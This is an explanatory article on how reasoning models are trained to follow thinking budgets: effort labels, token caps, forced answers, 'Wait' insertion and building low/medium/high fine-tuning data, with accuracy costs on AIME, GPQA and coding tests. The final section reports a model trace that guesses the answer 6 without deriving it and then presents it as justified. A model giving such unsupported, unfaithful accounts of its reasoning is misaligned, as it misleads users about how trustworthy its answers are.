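# Training reasoning models to follow thinking-budget instructions, and what shorter thinking costs in accuracy

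## Reasoning models, thinking tokens and the ways to state a budget

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI popularized the idea with o1 in late 2024, and DeepSeek followed about four months later with DeepSeek-R1 and a published training recipe. Most large language models now work this way. The intermediate steps raise accuracy on hard problems, especially in mathematics and programming, but they take time and cost money. Developers therefore train many models to follow a thinking budget, which is any instruction or limit on how much a model should think before it answers. A budget can be a word such as "low", a number of tokens or a position on a scale. Researchers study how to make models follow these budgets and how much accuracy models lose when they think less.

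In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, a survey of published training recipes, Raschka cautions against taking "reasoning" and "thinking" literally. As technical terms, they mean only that the model outputs an intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, in which it works through the question step by step.

### Tokens, traces and what they cost

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In ordinary English prose, 1,000 tokens are roughly 750 words. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of reasoning models with downloadable weights and a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

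Most reasoning models separate the reasoning trace from the answer with an opening and a closing marker, and the tokens between them are the thinking tokens. The gpt-oss models instead use labelled channels, with the trace in "analysis" and the answer in "final". Raschka notes that a developer could train the same model without the markers and likely reach similar scores. The markers let software find the trace and hide it from the user. Software can also enforce a thinking budget by inserting the closing marker itself, which ends the thinking.

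A model generates its tokens one after another, and each requires new computation, so longer traces take longer to produce. The larger gpt-oss model, for example, uses about 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters for every token. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) reports a speed of 140 tokens per second for Inkling-Small, a Thinking Machines model, on a server with eight graphics processors and a single user. At that speed, 2,000 thinking tokens take about 14 seconds and 20,000 take nearly two and a half minutes. The larger figure is realistic, since the smaller gpt-oss model averages more than 20,000 thinking tokens per problem on a hard mathematics exam.

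The bill grows in the same proportion. OpenAI charges for thinking tokens as output, although users of its programming interface (API) cannot see them, according to its guide for developers. The hosting company Together AI lists a price of $0.60 per million output tokens for the larger gpt-oss model on its page *gpt oss*. At that price, a trace of 2,000 tokens costs 0.12 cents and one of 20,000 tokens costs 1.2 cents, which comes to $1,200 and $12,000 for a million questions. Thinking tokens also take up space in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once.

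### How models learn to reason

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model further on examples that pair a prompt with a target response. The training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the target more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The targets may come from people or from another model, and developers often filter them before use. The model learns to imitate patterns in the examples, which can include length. If prompts labeled "low" always come with short traces and prompts labeled "high" with long ones, the model learns to match the length of its trace to the label.

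Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model without target responses. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check scores the final answer, and training makes successful behavior more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming because a program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. In the simplest version, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. When DeepSeek trained R1, it did not score the reasoning in the trace, but the model still learned to backtrack and correct its mistakes. DeepSeek also added a small reward for format, which taught the model to put its trace between the markers.

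To decide which attempts deserve reinforcement, many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from DeepSeek. The model generates several attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem. DeepSeek (2026), in its report on the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, describes the central step: subtract the group's average reward from each rollout's reward. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, this gives

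advantage of rollout i = rᵢ − (r₁ + … + r_G) / G

The original version of GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so before that division each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones.

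If all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. Adding a length penalty, which lowers the reward as a response gets longer, changes this. With a penalty of 0.1 per 10,000 tokens, four correct rollouts of 5,000 tokens would each get a reward of 0.95, and four of 15,000 tokens would each get 0.85. The average is 0.90, so training favors the shorter solutions. Most reinforcement learning methods for training a model to follow a budget vary this penalty, or a similar reward for length, with the instruction in the prompt.

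Some developers add on-policy distillation at the end of training, in which a student model writes its own responses and one or more teacher models correct them token by token. Developers can use this to train several models separately and then combine their skills in one.

### The tests

Research on thinking budgets often uses three mathematics tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic. MATH500 is a selection of 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a much harder contest for strong high-school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so grading is easy to automate. The contest has two papers a year with 15 problems each, and in a set of 30 problems, each one is worth 3.3 percentage points (pp) of accuracy. Careful researchers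 therefore run each problem many times and average the results.

The other two tests show whether findings from mathematics carry over to science and programming. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from online contests and records their dates, so researchers can restrict a test to problems that appeared after a model's training data ended.

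The best models now score close to the maximum on some of these tests. In a July 2026 comparison by Thinking Machines, nine models, including its own Inkling, scored between 94.2% and 99.9% on AIME 2026 and between 86.7% and 94.1% on GPQA Diamond. Inkling and several of the others ran at or near their highest effort settings. AIME is therefore of little use for ranking such models at full effort, but it can still show how far a score falls when the budget shrinks. To measure that fall, researchers need a baseline, usually an unconstrained model, meaning the comparable model trained or run without a thinking budget. Researchers also use the term test-time scaling for the rise in accuracy when a model may use more tokens per question.

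### Ways to state a budget

The simplest control turns thinking on or off. Raschka, drawing on the Qwen3 technical report, describes two ways to do this in Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A user can write the flag /no_think in the prompt, and the model has learned to respond without a thinking trace. A developer can also change a setting in the chat template, the code that turns a conversation into the single stream of tokens the model reads. The template then begins the model's response with an empty thinking block, made of an opening marker and a closing marker. Because the block has already ended, the model goes on to the answer. The template for GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, starts the response with only the closing marker.

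Qwen3 learned this switch in the third of its four post-training stages, which its developers named Thinking Mode Fusion. The first two stages, SFT on long traces and then reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, produced a model that always thinks. The third stage applied SFT again, on a mixture of examples. Those with the flag /think contained a full trace and an answer, while those with /no_think contained an empty thinking block and an answer. Thinking is the default, so a user can leave out /think. The last stage, general reinforcement learning, strengthened both behaviors. The resulting model could replace separate thinking and non-thinking models.

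Named modes offer more than two choices. gpt-oss has low, medium and high, set by a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation and sets its conditions. *Model openai/gpt-oss-20b Returns Explanations Instead of Minimal YAML*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, contains a complete example. It gives the model's identity, its knowledge cutoff date, the current date, the reasoning line and the list of valid channels, in that order. The position of the reasoning line matters when instructions conflict, because gpt-oss gives system messages priority over developer and user messages.

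Other developers word the instruction differently or put it elsewhere. DeepSeek V4's highest mode adds a passage to the system prompt that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." In the lower-effort mode of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chat template adds "reasoning effort: efficient" to the user's latest message.

A budget can also be a token count, as in Google's Gemini 2.5 models. According to Google Cloud's *Thinking*, developers could give Gemini 2.5 Pro a budget of 128 to 32,768 thinking tokens, and a budget of 0 turned thinking off in the smaller Flash models. Google describes the number as a soft limit, so actual use can vary. One of its code samples asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0 with a budget of 1,024 tokens. The example output shows 908 thinking tokens for an equation many students can solve at sight, which helps explain why developers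 want to control thinking length.

Effort values are also numbers, but they are levels on a scale rather than counts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts whole numbers from 1 to 100. DeepSeek puts the chosen number in place of {effort} in this line at the start of the system prompt: "Reasoning Effort: {effort} ...". Its API offers customers only three named settings, low (50), high (75) and max (100).

Inkling has a continuous effort scale from 0.0 up to, but not including, 1.0. Its instruction takes the form "Thinking effort level: 0.8". According to Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort*, the company's software inserts this as a separate system message before the first non-system message, and defaults to 0.9. The same page suggests 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.99 for the level above high.

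The names of effort levels mean different things for different models. "Low" is at the middle of DeepSeek's scale but in the lower third of Inkling's. Sources can also differ on a single model. Hugging Face treats an effort of 0.7 as Inkling's medium, while the company's own page gives 0.6. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) analyzed 15 models with downloadable weights and found an adjustable effort setting in six. The two gpt-oss models ran at low, medium and high, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM 5.2 at high and max, and Inkling at 0.70 and 0.99. A comparison of two models "at high effort" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the number of tokens each one used.

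### Settings in current products

By late 2026 the large American developers had mostly settled on named levels. OpenAI lists seven (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), though not every model accepts all of them. Anthropic's *Effort* lists five for Claude Fable 5.2, from low to max, with high as the default. Google introduced levels with Gemini 3, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, accepts low, medium or high. Among Chinese developers, Moonshot gives Kimi K3 low, high and max modes.

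Token counts have become a less common way to set a budget. Google now recommends thinking levels for Gemini 3 and later models, and according to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 reject requests that set a token budget for thinking. Fewer of the strongest models now let users turn thinking off. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept the value "none", and users cannot turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, still let users turn it off.

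Developers can also change the effort level during a conversation. According to the software company LangChain, they can attach a new level to a message for GPT-6, and that level applies until another message changes it. Claude Fable 5.2 has a similar option. An agent working on a long task can therefore plan at high effort and carry out routine steps at low effort.

Companies' settings also differ in which tokens they affect. Anthropic's effort level affects every token the model writes, including tool calls, not just the trace. At lower levels, Claude makes fewer and terser tool calls. Most length controls in the research literature apply to the trace or to the response as a whole, so results for them don't transfer directly to such products.

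### Learned instructions and hard caps

The model reads all of these instructions like any other text and has learned to adjust how much it writes in response, but nothing forces it to. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes thinking levels as relative guidelines. Even an effort of 0.0 steers Inkling toward answering without reasoning but does not guarantee that it will.

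This looseness appeared in a small informal test in which Hugging Face gave Inkling five questions about images at three effort levels. On a question about drug interactions, the model used 1,893 tokens at medium effort, 2,367 at high and 3,688 at max. On a bar exam question it used 1,117, 2,137 and 1,676, so it used fewer tokens at max than at high. Five questions are too few to draw conclusions from, but Thinking Machines also warns that a larger value does not guarantee a longer response on every sample. Adherence is how closely a model's token use matches its budget. Researchers can measure it directly when the budget is a token count, but a named mode sets no target, so they can only check whether the average length rises from one mode to the next.

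A hard cap is a limit that software enforces by stopping generation, whatever the prompt says about length. In OpenAI's API, the cap covers the trace and the answer together. If the trace uses it up, the response ends before any answer appears, and the customer still pays for the tokens. OpenAI therefore advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start to experiment. Inkling had this problem on one of Hugging Face's five questions. It answered correctly with 3,859 tokens at high effort but exceeded a 6,000-token limit at max effort. Software can avoid the empty response by closing the thinking block itself and making the model answer at once, a technique called forced answer or budget forcing.

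Developers can combine an instruction with a cap. Nemotron 3 Ultra lets them choose a mode, which influences how the model uses its thinking tokens, and separately cap the length of the trace. The cap applies regardless of how the model behaves, but the instruction works only if the model follows it. Raschka points out that the same line in an arbitrary model's prompt would not have the same effect.

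Developers often keep secret how they train a model to do this. OpenAI has not published how it trained gpt-oss to support its three modes. The model card says that a keyword in the system prompt selects the mode and that a higher level makes the average trace longer, but it does not describe the training data or the reward. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined SFT on examples with effort labels and reinforcement learning with a different length penalty for each label. Thinking Machines discloses slightly more about Inkling, whose training varied the system message and the penalty per token together.

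## What an untrained model does with a stated budget, and what a forced cut-off does

Telling a reasoning model how many tokens to think for has only a weak effect unless its developers trained it to follow such requests. Researchers measure the effect by comparing the thinking tokens a model used with the number in the prompt:

adherence error = (tokens used − tokens requested) / tokens requested

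An error of zero means the model used exactly as many tokens as the prompt requested, +1 means it used twice as many, and −0.5 means it used half as many.

### Asking for a number of tokens

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this error for two Qwen3 models on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Qwen3 had learned to turn thinking on and off, but not to match a token count. When the prompt asked for 256 thinking tokens, Qwen3-8B used 433 on average, an error of (433 − 256) / 256 = +0.69. When the prompt asked for 1,024, it used 735, an error of (735 − 1,024) / 1,024 = −0.28. The full results are averages over five runs with different random seeds:

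| Tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Error | Accuracy | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | +0.69 | 92.0% | 397 | +0.55 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | +0.30 | 90.0% | 479 | −0.06 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | −0.28 | 89.3% | 565 | −0.45 | 96.7% |

The larger model's error of −0.06 at 512 tokens probably reflects the length these problems usually take it, rather than adherence to the budget. Verma concludes that both models drift toward a length set by the problem, and that the request neither raises accuracy nor reduces cost. The claim about cost seems too strong, because Qwen3-8B used 41% fewer tokens when asked for 256 than when asked for 1,024, and its accuracy was no lower. Length still changed much less than the request did. Between the smallest and largest requests, each extra token requested added about 0.4 tokens for Qwen3-8B and 0.2 for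 the larger model. A customer who needs a firm limit could not rely on a stated budget, since 82.5% of Qwen3-8B's traces exceeded the 256-token budget.

The mismatch is much larger on harder problems. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from a later generation, on AIME 2024 and 2025. They inserted the sentence "You have a N-token reasoning budget" directly after the opening thinking marker, with N set to 4k or 16k. The model could generate up to 64k tokens every time, so only the stated budget varied.

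Without a stated budget, the average response was 27.3k tokens long. With a stated budget of either 4k or 16k tokens, it was 23.4k, almost six times the smaller budget. This suggests that the model reacted to the presence of a budget sentence but hardly at all to the number in it. Accuracy was 76.1% without the sentence, 76.1% with the 4k budget and 77.2% with the 16k budget. Moving the sentence to the system prompt or the user's message made little difference.

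Some training on limits may not fix this. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a reasoning model, s1-32B, by fine-tuning an existing model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. They then stated limits in the prompt in several ways and checked how often the model's average use on AIME 2024 stayed within them. With a token limit, it did so in two of five runs. They report that the model could not count tokens reliably even after training to do so. With a limit on the number of steps, each about 100 tokens long, the model stayed within the limit in three of five runs. However, it wrote longer steps when allowed fewer, so the total hardly changed.

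### Why a label that never varies cannot teach control

Zavidnyi and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3.5-4B with the budget sentence included. During reinforcement learning, one version always saw a budget of 4k tokens and the other always saw 16k, and the stated budget was also the actual limit on each rollout. The researchers then tested both versions on AIME with 64k tokens available, with and without the sentence.

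| Model | Mean tokens without the sentence | Mean tokens with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, 4k sentence | 27.3k | 23.4k | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Trained with 4k | 5.6k | 2.5k | 52.2% | 38.3% |
| Trained with 16k | 10.6k | 9.3k | 65.0% | 59.4% |

The budget sentence has more effect on the trained versions than on the untrained model, but most of the shortening occurs without it. Training with the 4k sentence cut the average response from 27.3k to 5.6k tokens even when the test prompt mentioned no budget. Adding the sentence to the prompt shortened responses to well below 4k and lowered accuracy by another 13.9 percentage points. The model had mostly learned to write less, whatever the prompt said. Zavidnyi and colleagues found the same general shortening in models trained under a fixed limit with no budget sentence.

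The reason is that a constant label gives the model nothing to gain from reading it. Suppose that a problem has a quick solution of 3,000 tokens, which is right half the time, and a careful one of 9,000 tokens, which is always right. A correct answer within the limit scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The expected rewards are then:

| What the model does | Limit of 4k | Limit of 16k | Average |
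|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the quick solution | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always writes the careful solution | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chooses according to the label | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

If every training prompt says 4k, a model that always writes the quick solution gets a reward of 0.5, the same as a model that reads the label, so training doesn't favor reading it. Once the prompts mix both labels and the reward depends on the label, a model that reads the label gets a higher reward than one that always writes the same kind of solution. Similarly, if every SFT example has the same label, the label carries no information about how long the response should be.

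### Stopping the trace from outside

A hard cap on its own often leaves no answer to grade. In one of Verma's runs, Qwen3-8B had thinking turned on and a 256-token cap on the whole response. Every response hit the cap, the average answer was zero tokens long, and accuracy was 8.4%.

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing to avoid this. Zavidnyi and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-4B in the following way:

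1. The model generates as usual until it finishes or reaches the token limit.
2. If the response already contains a readable answer, the software leaves it alone.
3. Otherwise, the software keeps the unfinished trace and adds the end-of-thinking marker and an answer cue, such as "Final Answer:".
4. The model continues from there within a short answer window. The window is 120 tokens for AIME, 16 for GPQA Diamond and 1,024 for LiveCodeBench, where the answer is a whole program.

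What the model writes in that window depends on how far the trace had got. One AIME problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. The number is 5,694, and the required answer is 5 + 694 = 699. Qwen3.5-4B was still checking its equations when it reached 4,096 tokens, and its forced answer was 10. On the same problem, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B was stopped at 2,048 tokens and answered 1300, which is outside the range of AIME answers. On a GPQA question about telling two energy levels apart, Qwen3.5-4B had already settled on the correct option and was considering other readings of the question when it was cut off, so it still answered correctly.

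A forced answer can also contradict what the model has already worked out in its trace. In another GPQA example, Google's Gemma4-E2B had derived a term that appeared in only one of the four options, but it chose a different option when forced to answer.

Qwen3 uses the same technique for its thinking budget. When the trace reaches the user's limit, software inserts a sentence that mentions the user's limited time and ends "I have to give the solution based on the thinking directly now." It then closes the thinking block. An Yang, Anfeng Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Qwen3 Technical Report* that they did not explicitly train the model to answer from an incomplete trace. They attribute the ability to Thinking Mode Fusion, the stage that taught Qwen3 to answer after a full trace and after an empty one, the two cases an unfinished trace falls between.

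That explanation is plausible, but they don't compare the model with its version before that stage. Mode fusion also cannot be necessary, since s1-32B could answer from a cut trace after fine-tuning only on complete traces. Other developers do include cut traces in their training data. For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy on four tests in mathematics, programming and science rose smoothly with the budget. The team expected further gains beyond 32k tokens but left testing this for later work.

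Forced answers are also useful for models that fail to stop. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B kept reasoning indefinitely on a noticeable share of test questions. Their benchmark scores were close to zero without a cap, so the evaluators forced every thinking model to stop at 32k tokens. They suspect that the smallest Qwen models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs, because the larger ones stop much more reliably.

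### What a forced answer gains

A fair comparison gives ordinary generation the same total number of tokens as forced answering, including the answer window. Zavidnyi and colleagues made this comparison for Qwen3.5-4B. Each cell below gives accuracy for ordinary generation, then for forced answers.

| Thinking limit | AIME | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.6% → 9.4% | 4.0% → 60.3% | 5.3% → 19.8% |
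| 8k | 5.6% → 21.7% | 31.3% → 66.8% | 19.6% → 29.5% |
| 16k | 34.4% → 45.6% | 69.5% → 75.8% | 28.8% → 36.4% |
| 32k | 65.0% → 69.4% | 78.1% → 77.3% | 42.7% → 48.4% |
| 64k | not available → 79.4% | 78.3% → 79.5% | 44.4% → 54.3% |

At 4k tokens, forcing an answer raises accuracy by 56.2 percentage points on GPQA but only 8.9 on AIME. The share of unfinished responses doesn't explain the difference, because the model failed to finish 96% of the time on GPQA and every time on AIME.

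Part of the explanation is guessing, which succeeds 25% of the time on GPQA but only 0.1% of the time on AIME. Guessing cannot explain all of it, because 60.3% is far above 25%. As a rough correction, suppose the model either knows the answer or picks an option at random. It then knew 47% of the answers when it scored 60.3%, and 71% when it reached its full score of 78.3%. By this estimate, about two thirds of what the model could eventually work out on GPQA was available after 4k tokens. On AIME, the forced score at 4k is only about an eighth of the score at 64k.

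The tests also differ in how useful an unfinished trace is. A science question may depend on recalling one principle, after which the model spends thousands of tokens checking its answer. An AIME solution is often a chain of calculations, and the model does not have the final number until it completes the last step.

Forcing an answer stops helping once the limit is high enough for nearly all responses to finish. On GPQA, only 0.5% of ordinary responses were unfinished at 32k, so the 0.8 pp drop from forcing an answer is probably noise. On LiveCodeBench, 45% were still unfinished at 64k, which is why forcing an answer still adds 9.9 pp.

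### Cutting a trace to a fraction of its length

A fixed token limit shortens only the traces that exceed it. In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cut every trace by the same proportion instead. They let Qwen3-14B write its full trace, kept the first 10%, 20% or more, and had the model answer from that part. This saves no computation, since the model writes the whole trace first, but it shows how accuracy rises as more of the trace is kept. Their AIME problems are from 2022 to 2024.

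| Share of trace kept | MATH500 | Mean tokens on MATH500 | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 86.3% | 899 | 22.9% | 39.4% |
| 10% | 87.4% | 1,563 | 33.1% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 89.2% | 1,880 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 2,171 | 42.9% | 42.0% |
| 40% | 92.2% | 2,473 | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| 50% | 92.8% | 2,853 | 54.7% | 46.9% |
| 60% | 93.6% | 3,245 | 57.6% | 47.4% |
| All | 94.4% | 4,904 | 74.4% | 63.1% |

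Cutting the trace in half lowers the score by only 1.6 pp on MATH500, but by 19.7 pp on AIME. The GPQA results complicate the comparison in the previous table, because the first 30% of the trace adds only 2.6 pp to the GPQA score without thinking, and half the trace still scores 16.2 pp below the full one. Forcing an answer raises the GPQA score so much partly because the alternative is no answer. The model already gets many of these questions right without thinking, so a large gain from forcing does not mean that the rest of the trace was useless.

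The model can also continue its reasoning in the answer. With 10% of the trace, the average AIME output was still 5,884 tokens, although a tenth of the full output would be about 1,600. The model therefore wrote more than 4,000 tokens after its thinking block had ended. An answer window of 120 tokens prevents this. A developer who wants to control the bill has to limit the answer as well as the thinking.

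Yang and colleagues also compared fixed caps with a prompt that encouraged shorter output. With thinking capped at 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-14B reached 91.2% accuracy on MATH500 with an average output of 3,315 tokens. With the prompt, it reached the same accuracy with an average of 3,131 tokens. On fairly easy problems, asking for brevity can therefore save as many tokens as a cap, but it doesn't let the user choose a particular length.

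Their own method needs no training either. It gives the model an empty thinking block and then starts a new block with the word "Okay", which usually opens Qwen3's traces. The empty block encourages a direct answer and "Okay" encourages reasoning, which together produce a middle level of effort, with 92.1% accuracy and 2,589 tokens. The effect depends on patterns the model learned in training. When the researchers replaced "Okay" with "We" for Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 92.3% to 82.2%, about the same as with thinking off. The method also provides only one middle level.

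A trace that software cuts short differs from one that the model finishes early. Muennighoff and colleagues generated responses repeatedly until one fitted the limit. For s1-32B on AIME 2024, a limit of 3,500 tokens took an average of 655 attempts per response, and accuracy was higher under tight limits than under loose ones. The researchers suspect that the short responses were on the right track from the start, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. Short thinking can therefore be accurate when the model finds a direct solution, but cutting off a long trace does not produce a direct solution.

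Caps can also lower success rates outside mathematics. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of agents that have different information and must coordinate their actions. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 out of 216 episodes but increased wrong actions from 97 to 109.

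### Prolonging thinking with "Wait"

Software can also make the model think for longer. When the model is about to end its trace, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait", and the model continues. In an example from *s1*, s1-32B counts two r's in "raspberry" and begins to end its trace. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the word, finds three and corrects its answer.

By blocking the end-of-thinking marker and adding "Wait", Muennighoff and colleagues raised s1-32B's score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%. The gain is two problems out of 30, from single runs without random sampling, so it is weak evidence. Adding "Wait" twice left MATH500 unchanged at 93.0% and raised GPQA from 57.6% to 59.6%. The AIME gains flattened after about six uses, and blocking the marker too often could make the model loop.

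*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most, if not all, of s1's rising accuracy curve to cutting traces short rather than to extending them with "Wait". When traces are heavily cut, accuracy rises as the limit loosens, even if the model never exceeds the score it gets with no limit. The paper also found that adding a fourth "Wait" improved s1's performance but adding a fifth reduced it. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) kept adding "Wait" until the trace reached a minimum length, which ranged from 256 to 16,384 tokens, and found that accuracy fell as the minimum rose.

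Adding "Wait" also does not undo the effects of training under a tight limit. When Zavidnyi and colleagues added it up to four times for a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a 4k-token limit, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem, but its accuracy with 64k tokens available did not change.

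## Building fine-tuning data for low, medium and high modes

To teach named modes through SFT, developers need examples whose prompts contain a label as well as a problem. Training on them lowers this quantity:

loss = −Σ wₜ × log p(tokenₜ | label, problem, earlier tokens of the response)

The sum runs over the tokens of the response. The weight w is normally 1, but developers can mask tokens that the model should use as context but not learn to generate, by setting their weight to 0.

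A mode label lowers the loss only if it helps the model predict the response. A model can often predict the length of a solution from the problem alone. If every "low" example were an easy problem and every "high" example a hard one, the model could match the lengths without using the label. The most informative data therefore contain correct responses of several lengths to the same problem. Models without budget training rarely write these on request, so developers have found several other ways to get them.

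### Sampling three lengths from one teacher

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, used a teacher with no modes of its own. This was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They wanted to teach low, medium and high effort to two models that did not yet reason at length, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They built the data in six steps:

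1. They took problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of competition mathematics.
2. QwQ answered each problem under three system prompts. The low prompt gives it "extremely limited time" and discourages verification unless absolutely necessary. The medium prompt allows sufficient time but asks it to weigh depth against cost. The high prompt offers "unlimited time" and encourages it to try several methods and check its steps.
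3. They kept a problem only if QwQ solved it under all three prompts.
4. They sorted the three responses by length and called the shortest one low and the longest one high, whichever prompt had produced it.
5. They dropped the problem unless every pair of responses differed by more than 300 tokens.
6. They attached the low, medium and high system prompts to the sorted responses.

About 1,300 problems and 3,900 responses remained. The numbers differ slightly between the two student models because each uses its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so the same response can have a different token count for each model.

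| Student | Problems | Mean tokens, low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 1,256 | 1,532 | 2,460 | 3,648 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,312 | 1,588 | 2,536 | 3,768 |

The team sorted the responses by length because QwQ followed the system prompts poorly. Sorting makes every label correct, but it also weakens the connection between the prompt and the response's content. Three attempts under the same prompt would also differ in length by chance, and sorting would still label them low, medium and high. A "low" response may therefore include the checking that the low prompt discourages. The labels are also relative to the problem, so a low response to a hard problem can be longer than a high response to an easy one.

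The requirement that QwQ succeed three times favors easier problems. If QwQ solves a problem with the same probability p in every mode and the attempts are independent, the problem stays in the dataset with probability p³, which is 73% when p is 0.9, 12.5% when p is 0.5 and under 3% when p is 0.3. The response lengths also suggest that the dataset favors easier problems. QwQ averages 2,416 tokens on MATH500, where it scores 92.0%, and 7,637 tokens on AIME 2024, where it scores 45.3%. The medium responses in the training data are about as long as its MATH500 responses, and the high ones are only half as long as its AIME responses. The students were therefore trained on few examples of how to shorten a solution to an AIME-level problem.

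A response can reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning. Yang and colleagues took 100 of the training problems and had GPT-4o divide each response into rounds, where a round is a stretch of solving or checking that reaches a final answer. Longer responses contained more rounds and more rounds with mistakes. A model trained on these responses can learn to recover from errors, but it also learns to reproduce them. The team suspects that this is why its models did worse on easy tests at high effort.

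They then built a second dataset by having the Qwen student answer 50,000 more problems once at each effort level and keeping the shortest correct response to each problem. Adding the low-effort responses from the first dataset brought the total to about 26,000 examples. These examples have no mode labels and train a model to choose its own response length.

### Cutting long traces

In *ThinkDial*, He, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made short traces by cutting long ones, so they did not need a teacher model that could reason briefly. They used complete traces with correct answers as the high examples, then kept about the first 50% of each trace for medium and about the first 25% for low. To each shortened trace, they added a sentence explaining why the thinking stops. The medium sentence mentions balancing depth with efficiency, and the low one begins "I need to prioritize speed". After the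 end-of-thinking marker, a model wrote a new answer based on the shortened trace. They kept the example only if the result was coherent and the answer correct. For the labels, they reused the three system prompts of Yang and colleagues word for word.

| Mode | Examples | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2,197 | 9,440 |
| Medium | 2,197 | 5,125 |
| Low | 2,132 | 1,303 |

The medium examples are 54% as long as the high ones, close to the intended half, but the low examples are only 14% as long, well below the intended quarter. Most of this gap probably comes from 800 GSM8K problems with an empty thinking block, which the team added to the low mode to teach the model to answer concisely. If the 2,132 low examples include these 800, the other 1,332 average at most 2,085 tokens, closer to the 2,360 expected at a quarter. The correctness filter may account for the rest, since a quarter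 of a trace is more likely to be enough when the solution is short.

He and colleagues mixed these examples with 12,000 ordinary reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 had written for the Light-R1 dataset. They took 3,000 from the dataset's second training stage and 9,000 at random from its first. The ordinary traces protect the model's general ability to reason. When the team doubled the mode examples to 12,000, the model reasoned for less time in every mode, including high.

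Cutting also limits what the model can learn from the label. All three versions of a problem come from one trace, so their first quarter is identical. The label helps predict the next token only at the quarter mark, where the low version stops, and at the halfway mark, where the medium version stops. The model can learn from this when to stop, but it sees no example of a more direct approach to a hard problem.

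### One problem in three modes

He and colleagues illustrate their data with a geometry problem. Two circles touch at A, and a line touches the first circle at B and the second at C. Line BA, extended through A, meets the second circle again at D. The task is to find the length of CD, given that BA is 5 and AD is 4.

By the tangent-secant theorem, BC² = BA × BD = 5 × 9 = 45. Angle BAC is a right angle, so AC² = 45 − 25 = 20. Angle CAD is also a right angle, so CD² = 20 + 16 = 36 and CD = 6.

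The high-mode trace runs to more than 20,000 tokens without finding this solution. Near the end it reaches 4√5/3 (about 2.98) and rejects it. It then supposes that the correct answer is 6 and that an earlier step was miscalculated, and it ends "given the time I've spent, I'll go with 6", although the system prompt had offered unlimited time. The answer after the trace gives the correct value of BC² and mentions similar triangles, but it contains no calculation that leads from that value to 6.

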